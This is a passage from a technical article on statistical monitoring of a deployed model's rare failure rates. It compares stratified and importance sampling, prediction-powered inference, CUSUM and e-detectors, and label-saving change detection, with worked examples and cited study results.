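Neyman allocation cuts the variance about sixfold compared with random sampling. Computing it exactly requires the failure rates the operator is trying to estimate, but a rough guess is good enough here because even an equal split cuts the variance 4.6-fold.

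Under Neyman allocation, the outputs that the grader did not flag account for about three-quarters of the remaining variance, even though they contain only a tenth of the failures. Checking 23,040 unflagged outputs a month would find 0.23 failures on average, so in about four months out of five it would find none.

In those months the formula sets the failure rate of the unflagged stratum to zero, so the estimate covers only the flagged failures and averages 0.9 in 10,000. The usual standard error is also misleading, because the estimated variance is zero for a stratum in which the checkers found no failures, and the calculation therefore omits the largest source of uncertainty. When the checkers find an unflagged failure, that one failure raises the estimate by 0.43 in 10,000, or 43 failures a day. The estimates are right on average over many months, but they are slightly low in most months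 and much too high in the others.

A more informative report would give an estimate of the failures among flagged outputs and an upper limit on the failures among unflagged ones. After a month in which checks of unflagged outputs found no failures, the operator could say that the grader was catching about 90 failures a day and missing at most 129. The true number missed is ten a day, but the operator cannot establish that by changing which flagged outputs to check.

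Checking unflagged outputs is also the only way to catch a new kind of failure that the grader does not recognise. If an update added 1,000 such failures a day, checking 768 unflagged outputs a day would find about 0.8 a day.

### Importance sampling

Many graders produce a score rather than a simple flag, and importance sampling can use all of that information. The operator gives each output x its own probability q(x) of being drawn for a check. Under plain random sampling the probability would be p(x), which is one in a million for each of a day's outputs. To undo the deliberate imbalance, every failure that the checkers find counts with a weight of p(x)/q(x), and the estimate is the average

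(1/n) × Σ zᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where zᵢ is 1 if the i-th checked output is a failure and 0 if it is not. The estimate is unbiased as long as every possible failure has some chance of selection.

Suppose half of all draws go to the 10,089 flagged outputs. A flagged output is then about 50 times as likely to be drawn as under random sampling, so a flagged failure gets a weight of 0.02. An unflagged output is about half as likely to be drawn, so an unflagged failure gets a weight of 1.98. The variance is almost the same as for the even split in the table above.

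The ideal q would draw only failures, but that would require knowing which outputs are failures before checking them. In practice, operators make q(x) proportional to s(x)^α, where s(x) is the grader's risk score and α controls how strongly the sample favours high scores. With α = 1, an output with a thousandth of another's score is a thousand times less likely to be drawn. If it is drawn and is a failure, it gets a thousand times the weight and can dominate the result. With α = 0.25, the ratio is only 5.6, which makes sampling somewhat less efficient but limits the effect of failures with low risk scores.

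*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* describes a live system with two safeguards. The system recalculates its estimate on repeated resamples of the day's labels to measure how much it varies, and it warns when a few heavily weighted violations determine the result. It also reports an effective sample size, which falls as the weights become more uneven. This number can understate the estimate's precision. For 1,000 labels split evenly between flagged and unflagged outputs, the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 510, but those labels estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 4,600 random labels would. The formula uses only the weights and doesn't account for where failures are likely to be.

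### Combining strata and importance weights

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two methods. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide a batch of outputs into strata.
2. Give each stratum labels in proportion to its size.
3. Within each stratum, draw outputs according to their risk scores and weight the failures as in importance sampling.
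4. Add up the strata's estimated failure rates, each multiplied by the stratum's share of the traffic.

The combined method fixes the number of labels in each stratum, which removes chance variation in that number, and uses the risk scores to guide which outputs are labeled within the stratum. It beats stratified sampling with the same allocation if the risk scores reduce the variance on average across the strata, weighted by size. The scores can increase the variance in some strata as long as the reductions in others outweigh the increases.

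The paper's comparison with importance sampling alone has a flaw. Its proof assumes that the average weighted result in each stratum equals the stratum's failure rate. This is true only if importance sampling would have drawn from the strata in proportion to their sizes anyway. Let rⱼ be the share of its draws that land in stratum j, and let Tⱼ be the variance of a single weighted result when the weights are calculated within the stratum. Without the assumption, the variance of importance sampling minus that of the combined method, multiplied by n, is

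Σ wⱼ(wⱼ/rⱼ − 1)Tⱼ + the variance of wⱼπⱼ/rⱼ across draws

The first term is negative when importance sampling would send extra labels to the strata with the most variable results, because proportional allocation removes those extra labels. If the operator of the example service used the grader's flag to define the strata, the combined method would check only 10 flagged outputs a day, and its variance would be 4.6 times that of importance sampling with half the labels on flagged outputs. The operator can avoid this by defining strata by something else, such as language or customer type, and using the grader's scores within them. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro chose proportional allocation because Neyman allocation requires failure rates that are unknown in advance, but an operator can gain a lot from a crude guess at those rates, as the even split shows.

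They tested the methods on six classification datasets with known answers. The table gives each method's efficiency relative to random sampling. A value of 2 means the method needs half as many labels to reach the same error.

| Classifier's task | Failure rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed industrial task | 0.44% | 500 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
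| Undisclosed industrial task | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 2.46% | 50 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.7 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The combined method usually did best, especially with few labels. On the breast cancer data, risk scores alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but combining them with strata did better than random sampling. On a second set of handwritten digits, importance sampling alone did better than the combination, with an efficiency of 3.4 compared with 2.2. On MNIST with 100 labels, a version of importance sampling that revises its sampling plan as labels arrive did better still, with an efficiency of 10.3. A version of stratified sampling that also adapts to incoming labels had an efficiency of only 1.0, about the same as random sampling.

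The large gains on the two tasks with the lowest failure rates are encouraging for monitoring. But even the lowest of those rates is 44 times that of the example service, and all six models were classifiers, which produce their own confidence scores. An operator of a language model would normally need a separate grader to score free-form answers. The researchers also merged small strata, typically those with less than 0.5% of the data. A very precise grader might flag only 200 of a million outputs, or 0.02%, and merging would then combine this most important stratum with others.

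### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the grader's verdicts on all outputs and uses a random sample of labels to correct their average. If g is 1 for a flagged output and 0 for any other, and z is again 1 for a failure, the estimate is

average of g over all outputs − average of (g − z) over the labelled outputs

The second average measures how much the grader overstates the failure rate, so the estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the grader is. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen formula, this method requires no division and no separate estimates of recall and the false-positive rate. But the labelled outputs must have the same failure rate as current traffic. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate becomes biased when the labels come from an older set with a different rate.

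For rare failures, this simple version is worse than ignoring the grader. A random sample of 1,000 labels contains about ten false flags, but it could easily contain seven or thirteen by chance. That variation of three in 1,000 carries over directly into the correction. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard error of 31 in 10,000, about ten times that of the 1,000 labels alone.

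PPI++, a refined version, multiplies every grader verdict by a weight λ, which can be small if the grader is poor. The best λ in the example is about 0.009, so the grader barely affects the estimate and the variance falls by only 0.8%. When failures are rare and every output has a grader verdict, the variance falls by a fraction roughly equal to recall times precision. To halve the variance, a grader with 90% recall would need a precision of 56%, or about 72 false flags a day. A grader must meet the same standard for the Rogan–Gladen correction to match human labels.

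Chen and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts in large random samples, PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest attainable variance, the simple version has higher variance, and Rogan–Gladen has the highest of the three. On Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with a tenth of the votes used as labels, PPI++ gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen. The win rates were between 45% and 52%, so these results are weak evidence of how well the methods work on failures that occur once in 10,000 outputs.

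The same grader reduces variance by 0.8% when people label randomly chosen outputs, but by over 80% in stratified sampling, where it helps choose which outputs they label. Chen and colleagues outline a way to combine the two uses by weighting each labelled correction by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the strata are simply flagged and unflagged outputs, this adds nothing to stratified sampling, because the grader gives the same verdict on every output in a stratum. It can help if the grader also provides informative scores within each stratum.

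### Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, turn prediction-powered inference into an alarm. Before deployment, the operator calculates an upper limit U₀ on the model's normal failure rate. At every later step t, a few labelled outputs and a larger number of graded ones update the estimate of the average failure rate since monitoring began. A confidence sequence gives a lower limit Lₜ on that average. The monitor raises an alarm when

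Lₜ > U₀ + ε

where ε is the increase that the operator is willing to tolerate.

If the average failure rate never rises by more than ε, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, which the operator chooses in advance. This guarantee holds for any grader and any pattern of drift, as long as the labelled outputs at each step are a random sample of the current traffic. A bad grader can still delay the alarm. The operator can also adjust the weight on the grader over time, but only based on earlier steps. In most of the experiments, δ was 25%, a generous allowance for false alarms.

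In one experiment, researchers monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions from several benchmarks. Each step provided one labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. From step 200, the researchers mixed in harder questions that the model could not answer correctly, and the average failure rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The new monitor raised its alarm at about step 500. A monitor that used only the labels, following the earlier method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, raised its alarm at about step 530. The grader therefore shortened the delay from about 250 steps to about 220.

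Better graders helped more, as did adjusting the weight:

| Grader | Alarm step with a fixed weight of 1 | Alarm step with an adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

Compared with using labels alone, the weakest grader with a fixed weight barely shortened the delay before the alarm, while GPT-4.1 with an adaptive weight shortened it by about a third. In a separate image-classification test, the failure rate passed the limit at step 600. The new monitor responded at about step 760 and the labels-only monitor at about step 800, while a monitor without any labels did not respond during the test.

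These gains depend on failures being common enough for the grader's verdicts to reduce the variance. Using a grader also loosens the confidence sequence's limits, which have to allow for a wider range of estimates. A failure rate from labels alone always lies between 0 and 1, but the corrected estimate at a single step can lie anywhere from −η to 1 + η, where η is the weight on the grader. Zhang and colleagues derive an approximate condition for when the reduction in variance outweighs the wider range. In the example service, a weight of 1 fails that condition even if the failure rate rises tenfold, so the alarm would come later than with labels alone. The best weight reduces the variance by only about 1%, too little to change the delay noticeably.

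## Detecting that a rate has changed

An alarm rule such as "at least two failures in one day" uses only the current day's results. Quality engineers call this kind of rule a Shewhart chart. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) explains that ignoring earlier measurements keeps the rule simple but can make it unacceptably slow to detect small changes. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence across measurements instead.

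### How much evidence one check provides

Let p be the normal failure rate and q the higher rate that the operator wants to detect. The evidence from one check is the logarithm of its probability under q divided by its probability under p. If p is 1 in 10,000 and q is 2 in 10,000, the two possible results provide the following evidence:

failure: ln(0.0002/0.0001) = 0.693

good output: ln(0.9998/0.9999) ≈ −0.0001

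It takes about 6,900 good outputs to cancel the evidence from one failure.

The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average evidence per check once the rate has risen to q:

KL(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The formula gives 0.0000386 for a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000 and 0.00140, about 36 times as much, for a tenfold rise from the same starting rate. When failures are rare, the formula is close to p(r ln r − r + 1), where r is the ratio q/p. A doubling from 1 to 2 in 100,000 therefore provides only a tenth as much evidence per check as a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000.

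While the rate is still p, the average evidence per check is negative. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) show in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* how detectors use this by keeping a running total of the evidence. The total tends to fall before the change and rise after it, so the operator can watch for when it starts to rise.

### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

Page's method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), keeps a running total W that starts at zero and never falls below it. After each check, the monitor updates it by

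W = max(0, previous W + evidence from this check)

and raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. Resetting negative totals to zero stops a long normal period from building up a deficit that later failures would first have to cancel. W is in effect the evidence for a change at whichever past moment makes a change look most likely.

The Shiryaev–Roberts method adds up the evidence over all possible moments of change instead of taking the best one. It works with the probability ratio itself rather than its logarithm:

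R = (1 + previous R) × probability ratio of this check

For a doubling of the failure rate, each failure multiplies 1 + R by 2 and each good output multiplies it by 0.9999. Both methods store a single number.

The table shows how the CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts statistics change over a run of eight failures in the example service, with 1,000 checks a day. The alarm thresholds are 2.47 for CUSUM and 365,000 for Shiryaev–Roberts.

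| Day of failure | Days since the last failure | CUSUM total W | Shiryaev–Roberts total R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | – | 0.69 | 14,000 |
| 15 | 3 | 1.09 | 26,000 |
| 24 | 9 | 0.88 | 33,000 |
| 27 | 3 | 1.27 | 54,000 |
| 29 | 2 | 1.77 | 92,000 |
| 33 | 4 | 2.06 | 130,000 |
| 35 | 2 | 2.55 (alarm) | 216,000 |
| 36 | 1 | 3.15 | 393,000 (alarm) |

The nine days without failures before day 24 lowered the CUSUM total by more than the next failure raised it, so the total fell overall. The daily rule would never have raised an alarm, because no day had two failures.

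### How long detection takes

Veeravalli and Banerjee derive the average delay from Wald's identity. At the moment of the alarm, the average accumulated evidence equals the average evidence per check times the average number of checks. The delay is therefore roughly the threshold divided by the KL divergence. A CUSUM threshold of ln(γ) is high enough to guarantee a false-alarm interval of at least γ checks, which leads to what statisticians call the first-order law:

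average delay ≈ ln(γ) / KL(q‖p)

Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that no detector can beat this in the worst case as γ grows. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure if both rates are known. Under that measure, the change comes at the least favourable moment, which for CUSUM is when W is zero.

Suppose the operator of the example service accepts one false alarm a year, or one in 365,000 checks. The natural logarithm of 365,000 is 12.8. The law gives a detection delay of 12.8/0.0000386, or about 332,000 checks, for a doubling of the rate, which takes 332 days. The delay for a tenfold rise is about 9,100 checks, or nine days.

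The figure for a doubling looks too high, since an alarm that went off at random once a year would take 365 days on average. The law is accurate only for very long false-alarm intervals, and a year is too short because it contains only about 37 failures. Failures this rare arrive almost exactly as a Poisson process, so one can calculate CUSUM's average delay directly. In the last column below, each CUSUM's threshold is set to produce one false alarm a year.

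| Rise in the failure rate | KL divergence per check | Delay by the first-order law | Calculated CUSUM delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.0000108 | 1,184 days | 93 days |
| 2 times | 0.0000386 | 332 days | 46 days |
| 5 times | 0.000405 | 32 days | 9 days |
| 10 times | 0.00140 | 9.1 days | 3.4 days |

The law overstates the delay because a threshold of 12.8 is far too high. For a doubling of the rate, it would produce one false alarm in about 41,000 years. A threshold of 2.47 is enough to limit false alarms to one a year.

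With the same false-alarm interval of 214 days, CUSUM also detects a doubling of the rate sooner than the daily rule does, in about 36 days instead of 57. This spares users about 2,100 additional failures.

The first-order law is more useful for estimating how much longer detection takes when false alarms are made rarer. Making the false-alarm interval ten times longer adds ln(10) = 2.3 to the evidence required, so detecting a doubling of the rate takes about 60 more days. The calculated delay rises from 46 days with one false alarm a year to 98 days with one in ten years and 156 days with one in a hundred.

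More labels shorten the delay almost in proportion. If the operator could label all million outputs a day, the law would predict detection of a doubling after about 510,000 outputs, or half a day, but the calculated delay is about five hours. By then users would have encountered about 22 additional failures, compared with 4,600 over a 46-day delay.

All these figures assume that the operator knows the normal failure rate. If the true rate is 1.5 in 10,000 instead of 1, the CUSUM designed to detect a doubling will raise a false alarm every 94 days rather than once a year. A month of checks is not enough to rule out an error of this size in the estimated rate.

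### Counting the outputs between failures

When failures are rare, a chart of daily counts is almost all zeros. For processes with very low defect rates, quality engineers often chart the number of good items between consecutive defects instead. Each failure then adds a data point, and an unusually short gap triggers the alarm.

In the example service the average gap between failures is 10,000 checks. An operator who wants one false alarm a year can raise an alarm whenever two successive failures come within 286 checks of each other. This rule takes 95 days on average to detect a doubling of the failure rate and 5 days to detect a tenfold rise, compared with 46 days and 3.4 days for CUSUM. It does poorly on the doubling because, like a Shewhart chart, it judges each gap on its own. Three successive gaps of 2,000, 3,000 and 2,000 checks would be strong evidence of a rise, but none is short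 enough to set off the alarm.

One remedy is to count the checks it takes to collect several failures. If the operator divides the failures into successive groups of five and raises an alarm when all five failures in a group occur within about 27,000 checks, the false-alarm interval is again a year. If the failure rate doubles at the start of a group, detection takes about 40 days. The delay is longest, about 65 days, when the rate doubles after the current group has already gone 27,000 checks without a failure.

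An operator can also run CUSUM using only the gaps between failures. When the test is set to detect a doubling of the failure rate, a failure after a gap of g checks changes W by about 0.693 − g/10,000, except when W resets at zero. W therefore rises if the gap is shorter than about 6,900 checks and falls if it is longer. This method gives the same alarms as updating W after every check, but the operator only has to update it after each failure.

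### Detectors that need no model of the changed behaviour

The classical forms of CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts require two exact probability distributions, one for before the change and one for after. An operator rarely has either, because the normal rate fluctuates from day to day and nobody knows in advance how much worse the next model update will be. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) replaces the probability ratios with bets of the kind used to build confidence sequences.

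One example of an e-detector is the combined capital of a series of gamblers. A new gambler arrives before every check with a capital of 1 and starts betting that the failure rate is above its normal level. If the rate is normal, no gambler's capital grows on average, so after n checks the combined capital of the n gamblers averages at most n. By definition, an e-detector's average value when monitoring stops is at most the average number of checks made by then, under any stopping rule, as long as nothing has changed.

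Suppose the alarm goes off when the combined capital reaches 365,000. The capital is then at least 365,000, so the average number of checks before a false alarm must also be at least 365,000. The operator needs no simulation or historical data to set the threshold.

The normal failure rate can also vary, as long as each output's probability of failure, given everything that came before, stays at or below a stated limit. Within that limit, one failure can make another more or less likely. The method also accepts scores between 0 and 1, such as a grade for how serious each failure was.

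Adding up the gamblers' capital gives a version of Shiryaev–Roberts, and taking the richest gambler's capital gives a version of CUSUM. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when the operator has no good model of normal behaviour. With the same threshold, the sum has the same guarantee as the maximum and always raises the alarm at least as early. In the example service, a Shiryaev–Roberts detector for a doubling of the failure rate, with a threshold of 365,000, has a false-alarm interval of between one and two years, because a single failure can carry R to at most about twice the threshold. The equivalent CUSUM threshold, 12.8, produces one false alarm in 41,000 years.

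A gambler who expects the rate to double bets too little to profit fully from a tenfold rise. Shin and colleagues therefore run several e-detectors with different stakes and average them, since an average of e-detectors is itself an e-detector. Covering every rise from a doubling to a tenfold increase raises the main term of the guaranteed delay by about 40%, according to their formula.

They demonstrated the method on the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They defined normal performance as losing by an average of at least one point and looked for a change to winning by an average of more than one. They assumed nothing about individual scores except that no game would end with a margin above 80 points. With a false-alarm interval of at least 1,000 games, the detector raised its alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to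 the team.

Until recently it was unclear how much delay this flexibility costs. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove a lower limit that applies to any set of possible normal distributions. As the false-alarm interval γ grows, the average delay cannot be shorter than about

ln(γ) / (smallest KL divergence between the changed distribution and any normal one)

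The proof divides time into blocks. If false alarms are rare overall, they must be very unlikely in at least one block. A detector would need an improbably large amount of evidence in a short time to raise the alarm in that block after a real change.

Ram and Ramdas then construct a detector that reaches this limit when the data lie between fixed bounds and the change raises their average above a stated level. Pass-or-fail labels meet this condition. For them, the smallest KL divergence is the one between the new failure rate and the highest normal rate. In the limit of rare false alarms, an operator therefore loses nothing by not knowing the size of the rise in advance. Like the first-order law, the result gives little information about the delay when the operator accepts one false alarm a year.

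These methods still require the operator to state a limit on the normal rate. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the approach to cases where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown and belong to the same class. This would suit an operator who wants to know whether the failure rate has changed but doesn't know what it was before.

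### Tests for harmful shifts

An operator can make any of these detectors ignore benign shifts by setting p to the highest tolerable failure rate instead of the current one. Often, however, the operator wants to tolerate some increase over a baseline that is only an estimate. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas allows for uncertainty in both the baseline and the failure rate since deployment. Like Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring, it raises an alarm when the lower limit on the failure rate since deployment exceeds the upper limit on the rate before deployment by more than the tolerated increase. Unlike that method, it uses only labels. The operator divides δ, the permitted probability of ever raising a false alarm, between the two limits.

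For rare failures, an imprecise baseline can limit which changes the test detects. Suppose the operator found three failures in 30,000 checks before deployment. The upper limit on the baseline rate is then 2.9 in 10,000, so the test will almost certainly miss a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000, even with unlimited labels after deployment. It would still detect a tenfold rise to 10 in 10,000.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on an image classifier trained on clean handwritten digits. They fed it labelled images in batches of 50 and set the alarm to go off if the error rate rose by more than 10 percentage points. Of the three distortions they show, only shifting the digits sideways or vertically was consistently harmful, although it looks the mildest to a person. In a second experiment, a model gave a set of possible answers for each photograph, and they tolerated a rise of 5 percentage points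 in how often the set omitted the correct answer. Only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog consistently caused a larger rise.

They also ran a method that tests for any change in the data. It gave similar results for two slow drifts, one harmless and the other severe enough to reduce accuracy noticeably. It consistently detected only abrupt changes. Its evidence of a change can also weaken over time, because data from after the change start to look normal.

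Because their test uses the average failure rate since deployment, a long period with few failures can hide a recent rise. Starting a new copy of the test at every check, and raising an alarm when any copy does, can avoid this. The combined test no longer limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole deployment, but the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ checks.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma et al., 2025) tests the current failure rate instead of the average. A single gambler bets that the rate exceeds a fixed limit, and the alarm goes off when the gambler's capital reaches 1/δ. If the rate never exceeds the limit, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is again at most δ.

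With this design, a gambler can lose a lot of money while the model is working well, and must win it back before detecting a change. Suppose the gambler bets steadily on a doubling of the rate in the example service, with δ = 10%. If the rate doubles on the first day, the capital must grow tenfold, which takes about 60 days by the ratio of evidence to KL divergence. If the rate doubles after a normal year, the logarithm of the capital has already fallen by an average of 11.2, and recovering that loss and then growing tenfold takes about 350 days. Timans and colleagues likewise find that the worst-case delay grows with the time before the change. They reduce the losses by basing each bet on past results, or only the most recent ones, and betting nothing when those results are below the limit.

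Their experiments compare this test with raising an alarm whenever the measured failure rate exceeds the limit. In one experiment, photographs of house numbers gradually replaced the everyday objects that a classifier was trained to recognise, and the monitor tracked how often the system misjudged which images were unfamiliar. The others used satellite images from successive years and measurements from a ship's gas turbine as it wore out. The limit on the failure rate and the permitted probability of a false alarm were both 10%. Each experiment monitored many possible settings of the model's decision threshold. The delays below are averaged over these settings and counted in steps, with one label per step.

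| Data | Results used | Delay of measured rate | Settings with over 10% false alarms | Delay of betting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images | all | 408 | 4% | 563 |
| Unfamiliar images | last 50 | 77 | 71% | 349 |
| Satellite images | last 365 | 137 | 3% | 239 |
| Ship turbine | all | 1,373 | 0% | 1,416 |
| Ship turbine | last 50 | 146 | 9% | 394 |

The betting test raised no false alarms in any of these experiments. Using only recent results shortened its delay considerably. It also made the measured rate fast, but almost useless on the unfamiliar images. Larger batches reduced the number of steps but not the number of labels. On the unfamiliar images, increasing the labels per step from 1 to 50 cut the betting test's delay from 349 steps to 131 but raised the number of labels from 349 to 6,550.

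A failure limit of 10% is a thousand times the failure rate in the example service. The guarantee against false alarms holds whatever the failure rate, but these delays show little about how quickly the test would detect rare failures.

### Watching many rates at once

An operator usually wants to monitor several kinds of failure. If each of K detectors may raise one false alarm a year, the operator can expect up to K false alarms a year. Timans and colleagues note this limitation in their own guarantee, which covers each setting over time but not all settings together.

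If K detectors each watch for one type of failure and together may raise one false alarm a year, the simplest correction is to divide that allowance equally, so that each may raise one false alarm every K years. For e-detectors, this means multiplying the threshold by K. The correction works even if the failure types are related, because the average of K e-detectors is also an e-detector, and it reaches the original threshold whenever any one of them reaches K times that threshold. The logarithm of the threshold rises by ln(K), which is about 2.3 for ten types of failure and 4.6 for a hundred.

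The added delay is ln(K) divided by the KL divergence, so it is longest for small changes. Suppose the example service has ten types of failure, each with a normal rate of 1 in 10,000, and one of them doubles. The calculated CUSUM delay is 46 days for an operator who watches only that type, 98 days for one who watches all ten, and 156 days for one who watches a hundred types.

Tracking failure rates by user group takes far more checks than tracking them by failure type. One label can show whether an output contains any of ten types of failure, but it covers only one user's output. If the operator divides the 1,000 daily checks equally among ten groups, each group's detector gets 100 a day and takes about 460 days to detect that the group's failure rate has doubled.

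An update that makes every type of failure more common is much easier to catch. If the rates of all ten types double and no output contains more than one type, the total rate rises from 10 to 20 in 10,000. A single CUSUM on the total, with one false alarm a year, detects this in about ten days. But if the rate of only one type doubles, the total rises by 10%, so the operator needs the separate detectors as well. Adding the total as an eleventh detector raises the evidence required from each by ln(11/10), or about 0.1.

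## Deciding when to pay for labels

The detectors in the previous section receive labels at a steady rate. In the example service, that means 1,000 checks a day, nearly all of them on days when nothing has changed. An operator could instead save labels while the evidence is reassuring and use them when something looks wrong.

### Sleeping after reassuring evidence

The simplest way to save labels is to check each output with a fixed probability, regardless of what earlier checks found. A monitor that checks half of all outputs needs about twice as many outputs to detect a change as one that checks them all. The example service already does this with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

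Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, proposed a rule that skips outputs only after reassuring results. Their data-efficient CUSUM keeps the running total W of ordinary CUSUM but lets it fall below zero:

1. While W is zero or higher, the monitor checks the next output and adds its evidence to W.
2. If W rises above the alarm threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.
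3. If W falls below zero, the monitor sleeps. It skips outputs and adds a small constant μ to W for each one, until W is back at zero.

The more reassuring the evidence, the further W falls and the longer the monitor sleeps. The operator chooses μ to fit the label budget. Before any change, and with a high alarm threshold, the share of outputs that the monitor checks is roughly

μ / (μ + KL(p‖q))

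where p is the normal failure rate, q is the rate to detect, and KL(p‖q) is the average evidence against a change from one check while the rate is still p. The operator can also limit how far W may fall. Without that limit the worst-case delay can be infinite, because one extremely reassuring measurement just before the change could put the monitor to sleep for any length of time.

For any fixed share of checks, data-efficient CUSUM adds at most a constant delay compared with CUSUM that uses every observation, and this constant does not grow as the operator makes false alarms rarer. Banerjee and Veeravalli simulated measurements whose mean rose by 0.75 standard deviations. Taking half of the measurements before the change lengthened the delay only slightly, and the delay was considerably shorter than when skipping half at random. Taking a quarter added about six time steps to the delay. In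 *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control*, Banerjee and Veeravalli (2011) used an earlier rule, which assumes that the operator knows how likely a change is at each step. They cut the observations before a change by up to 70% while keeping the delay within 10% of that with full sampling.

These savings do not carry over directly to rare failures. One simulated measurement provides about 0.28 units of evidence after the change, roughly 7,000 times as much as one label provides when the failure rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000. The delay in the example service therefore has to be calculated separately.

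A good output there lowers W by 0.0001, so the monitor normally checks one output, skips a batch, and checks another. With the alarm threshold of 2.47 from the previous section, skipping about 2,600 outputs each time gives an average of 1,000 labels a day and one false alarm a year. On an ordinary day the monitor makes about 380 checks. About every 26 days it finds a failure, which raises W to 0.69, and it then checks every output until W returns to zero. Returning to zero takes at least 6,900 checks and about 16,000 on average.

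If the failure rate doubles, this monitor takes about 25 days to raise the alarm, compared with 46 days for steady random checks. The earlier alarm spares users about 2,100 additional failures. However, each method uses about 46,000 labels after the change, and this monitor needs 37,000 of them in bursts that each cover about half an hour of traffic. It is therefore the better choice only if the operator can buy many labels at short notice. A team that can never check more than 1,000 outputs a day would spend 37 days on the bursts alone, so it would do better to check steadily.

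The rule also requires both p and q. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control* (Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee, 2024) removes the need to know q exactly by designing the monitor for the least favourable change in a given family. For failure rates, this is the smallest rise worth detecting, and any larger rise tends to produce stronger evidence. On public health data from the onset of a pandemic, the robust rule did nearly as well as the same detector without skipping. It still requires the normal rate, p, which the example operator knows only roughly.

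### Mixing cheap and expensive checks

A monitor can switch to a check that uses fewer resources instead of pausing. *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) gives the example of a battery-powered intruder detector with a motion sensor and a video sensor that is more accurate but uses more power.

Under their rule, the monitor starts with the better check and keeps using it while W is at least zero. When W falls below zero, the monitor switches to the cheaper check and runs a second CUSUM on those results, starting from a level that depends on how far W fell. It returns to the better check when the second CUSUM rises above zero or after a set number of consecutive cheaper checks. W then restarts at zero, so only the better check can raise it to the alarm threshold.

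The operator can set the share of time that each check is used before a change occurs. The detection delay is again at most a constant longer than if the best check were used all the time. In simulations with two checks used equally often, the rule detected the change sooner than switching between them at random. Lubenia and Banerjee extend the rule to any number of checks, and one of the options can be to run no check.

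For a language model, the better check would be a human label, and the cheap check would be a grader's verdict. The grader in the example catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good outputs. If failures double, its flags rise only from about 10,089 to 10,178 a day, so one verdict provides about a hundredth as much evidence as one label. But the grader can read all million outputs, so its verdicts together provide about ten times as much evidence a day as 1,000 labels.

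That figure depends on the false-positive rate staying exactly at 1%. Even a slight rise would add far more flags than the doubling does, so an alarm based on the flag count would often be false. If the flags only determine when people start checking, the same rise wastes labels but doesn't by itself cause an alarm.

### Why a monitor that relies on past labels must wait

Any monitor that schedules checks using only past labels has a blind spot. Suppose it checks one output in every 100 and the failure rate rises just after a check. The next 99 outputs pass before the monitor receives any information about the change. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, proves that no cleverer schedule avoids this cost:

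worst-case delay ≥ ln(A)/h + 1/b − smaller terms

The symbols have the following meanings:

- b is the label rate, the average share of outputs that the monitor labels before a change.
- h is KL(r‖τ), where τ is the highest tolerated failure rate and r is the rate after the change. It is the most evidence that one output can provide on average.
- A sets how rare false alarms must be. The probability of a false alarm within the first m outputs must be at most m/A.

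The first term is the time needed to collect evidence, as in the first-order law. The second is the wait for the first label after the change. A monitor with label rate b makes about bK checks in K outputs, so the gaps between checks average about 1/b outputs. The monitor can choose when to check, but bunching checks in one place leaves longer gaps elsewhere.

The wait for the first label after the change and the time needed to collect enough evidence add together because one follows the other. Until that first label, the monitor's labels are the same as if nothing had changed. The first label contributes only a limited amount of evidence, and each later output contributes at most h on average, so a longer wait doesn't reduce the evidence still to be collected. The wait is the full 1/b because worst-case delay allows the change to come immediately after a check. If changes came at random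 moments, the average wait under a regular schedule would be only half the gap between checks.

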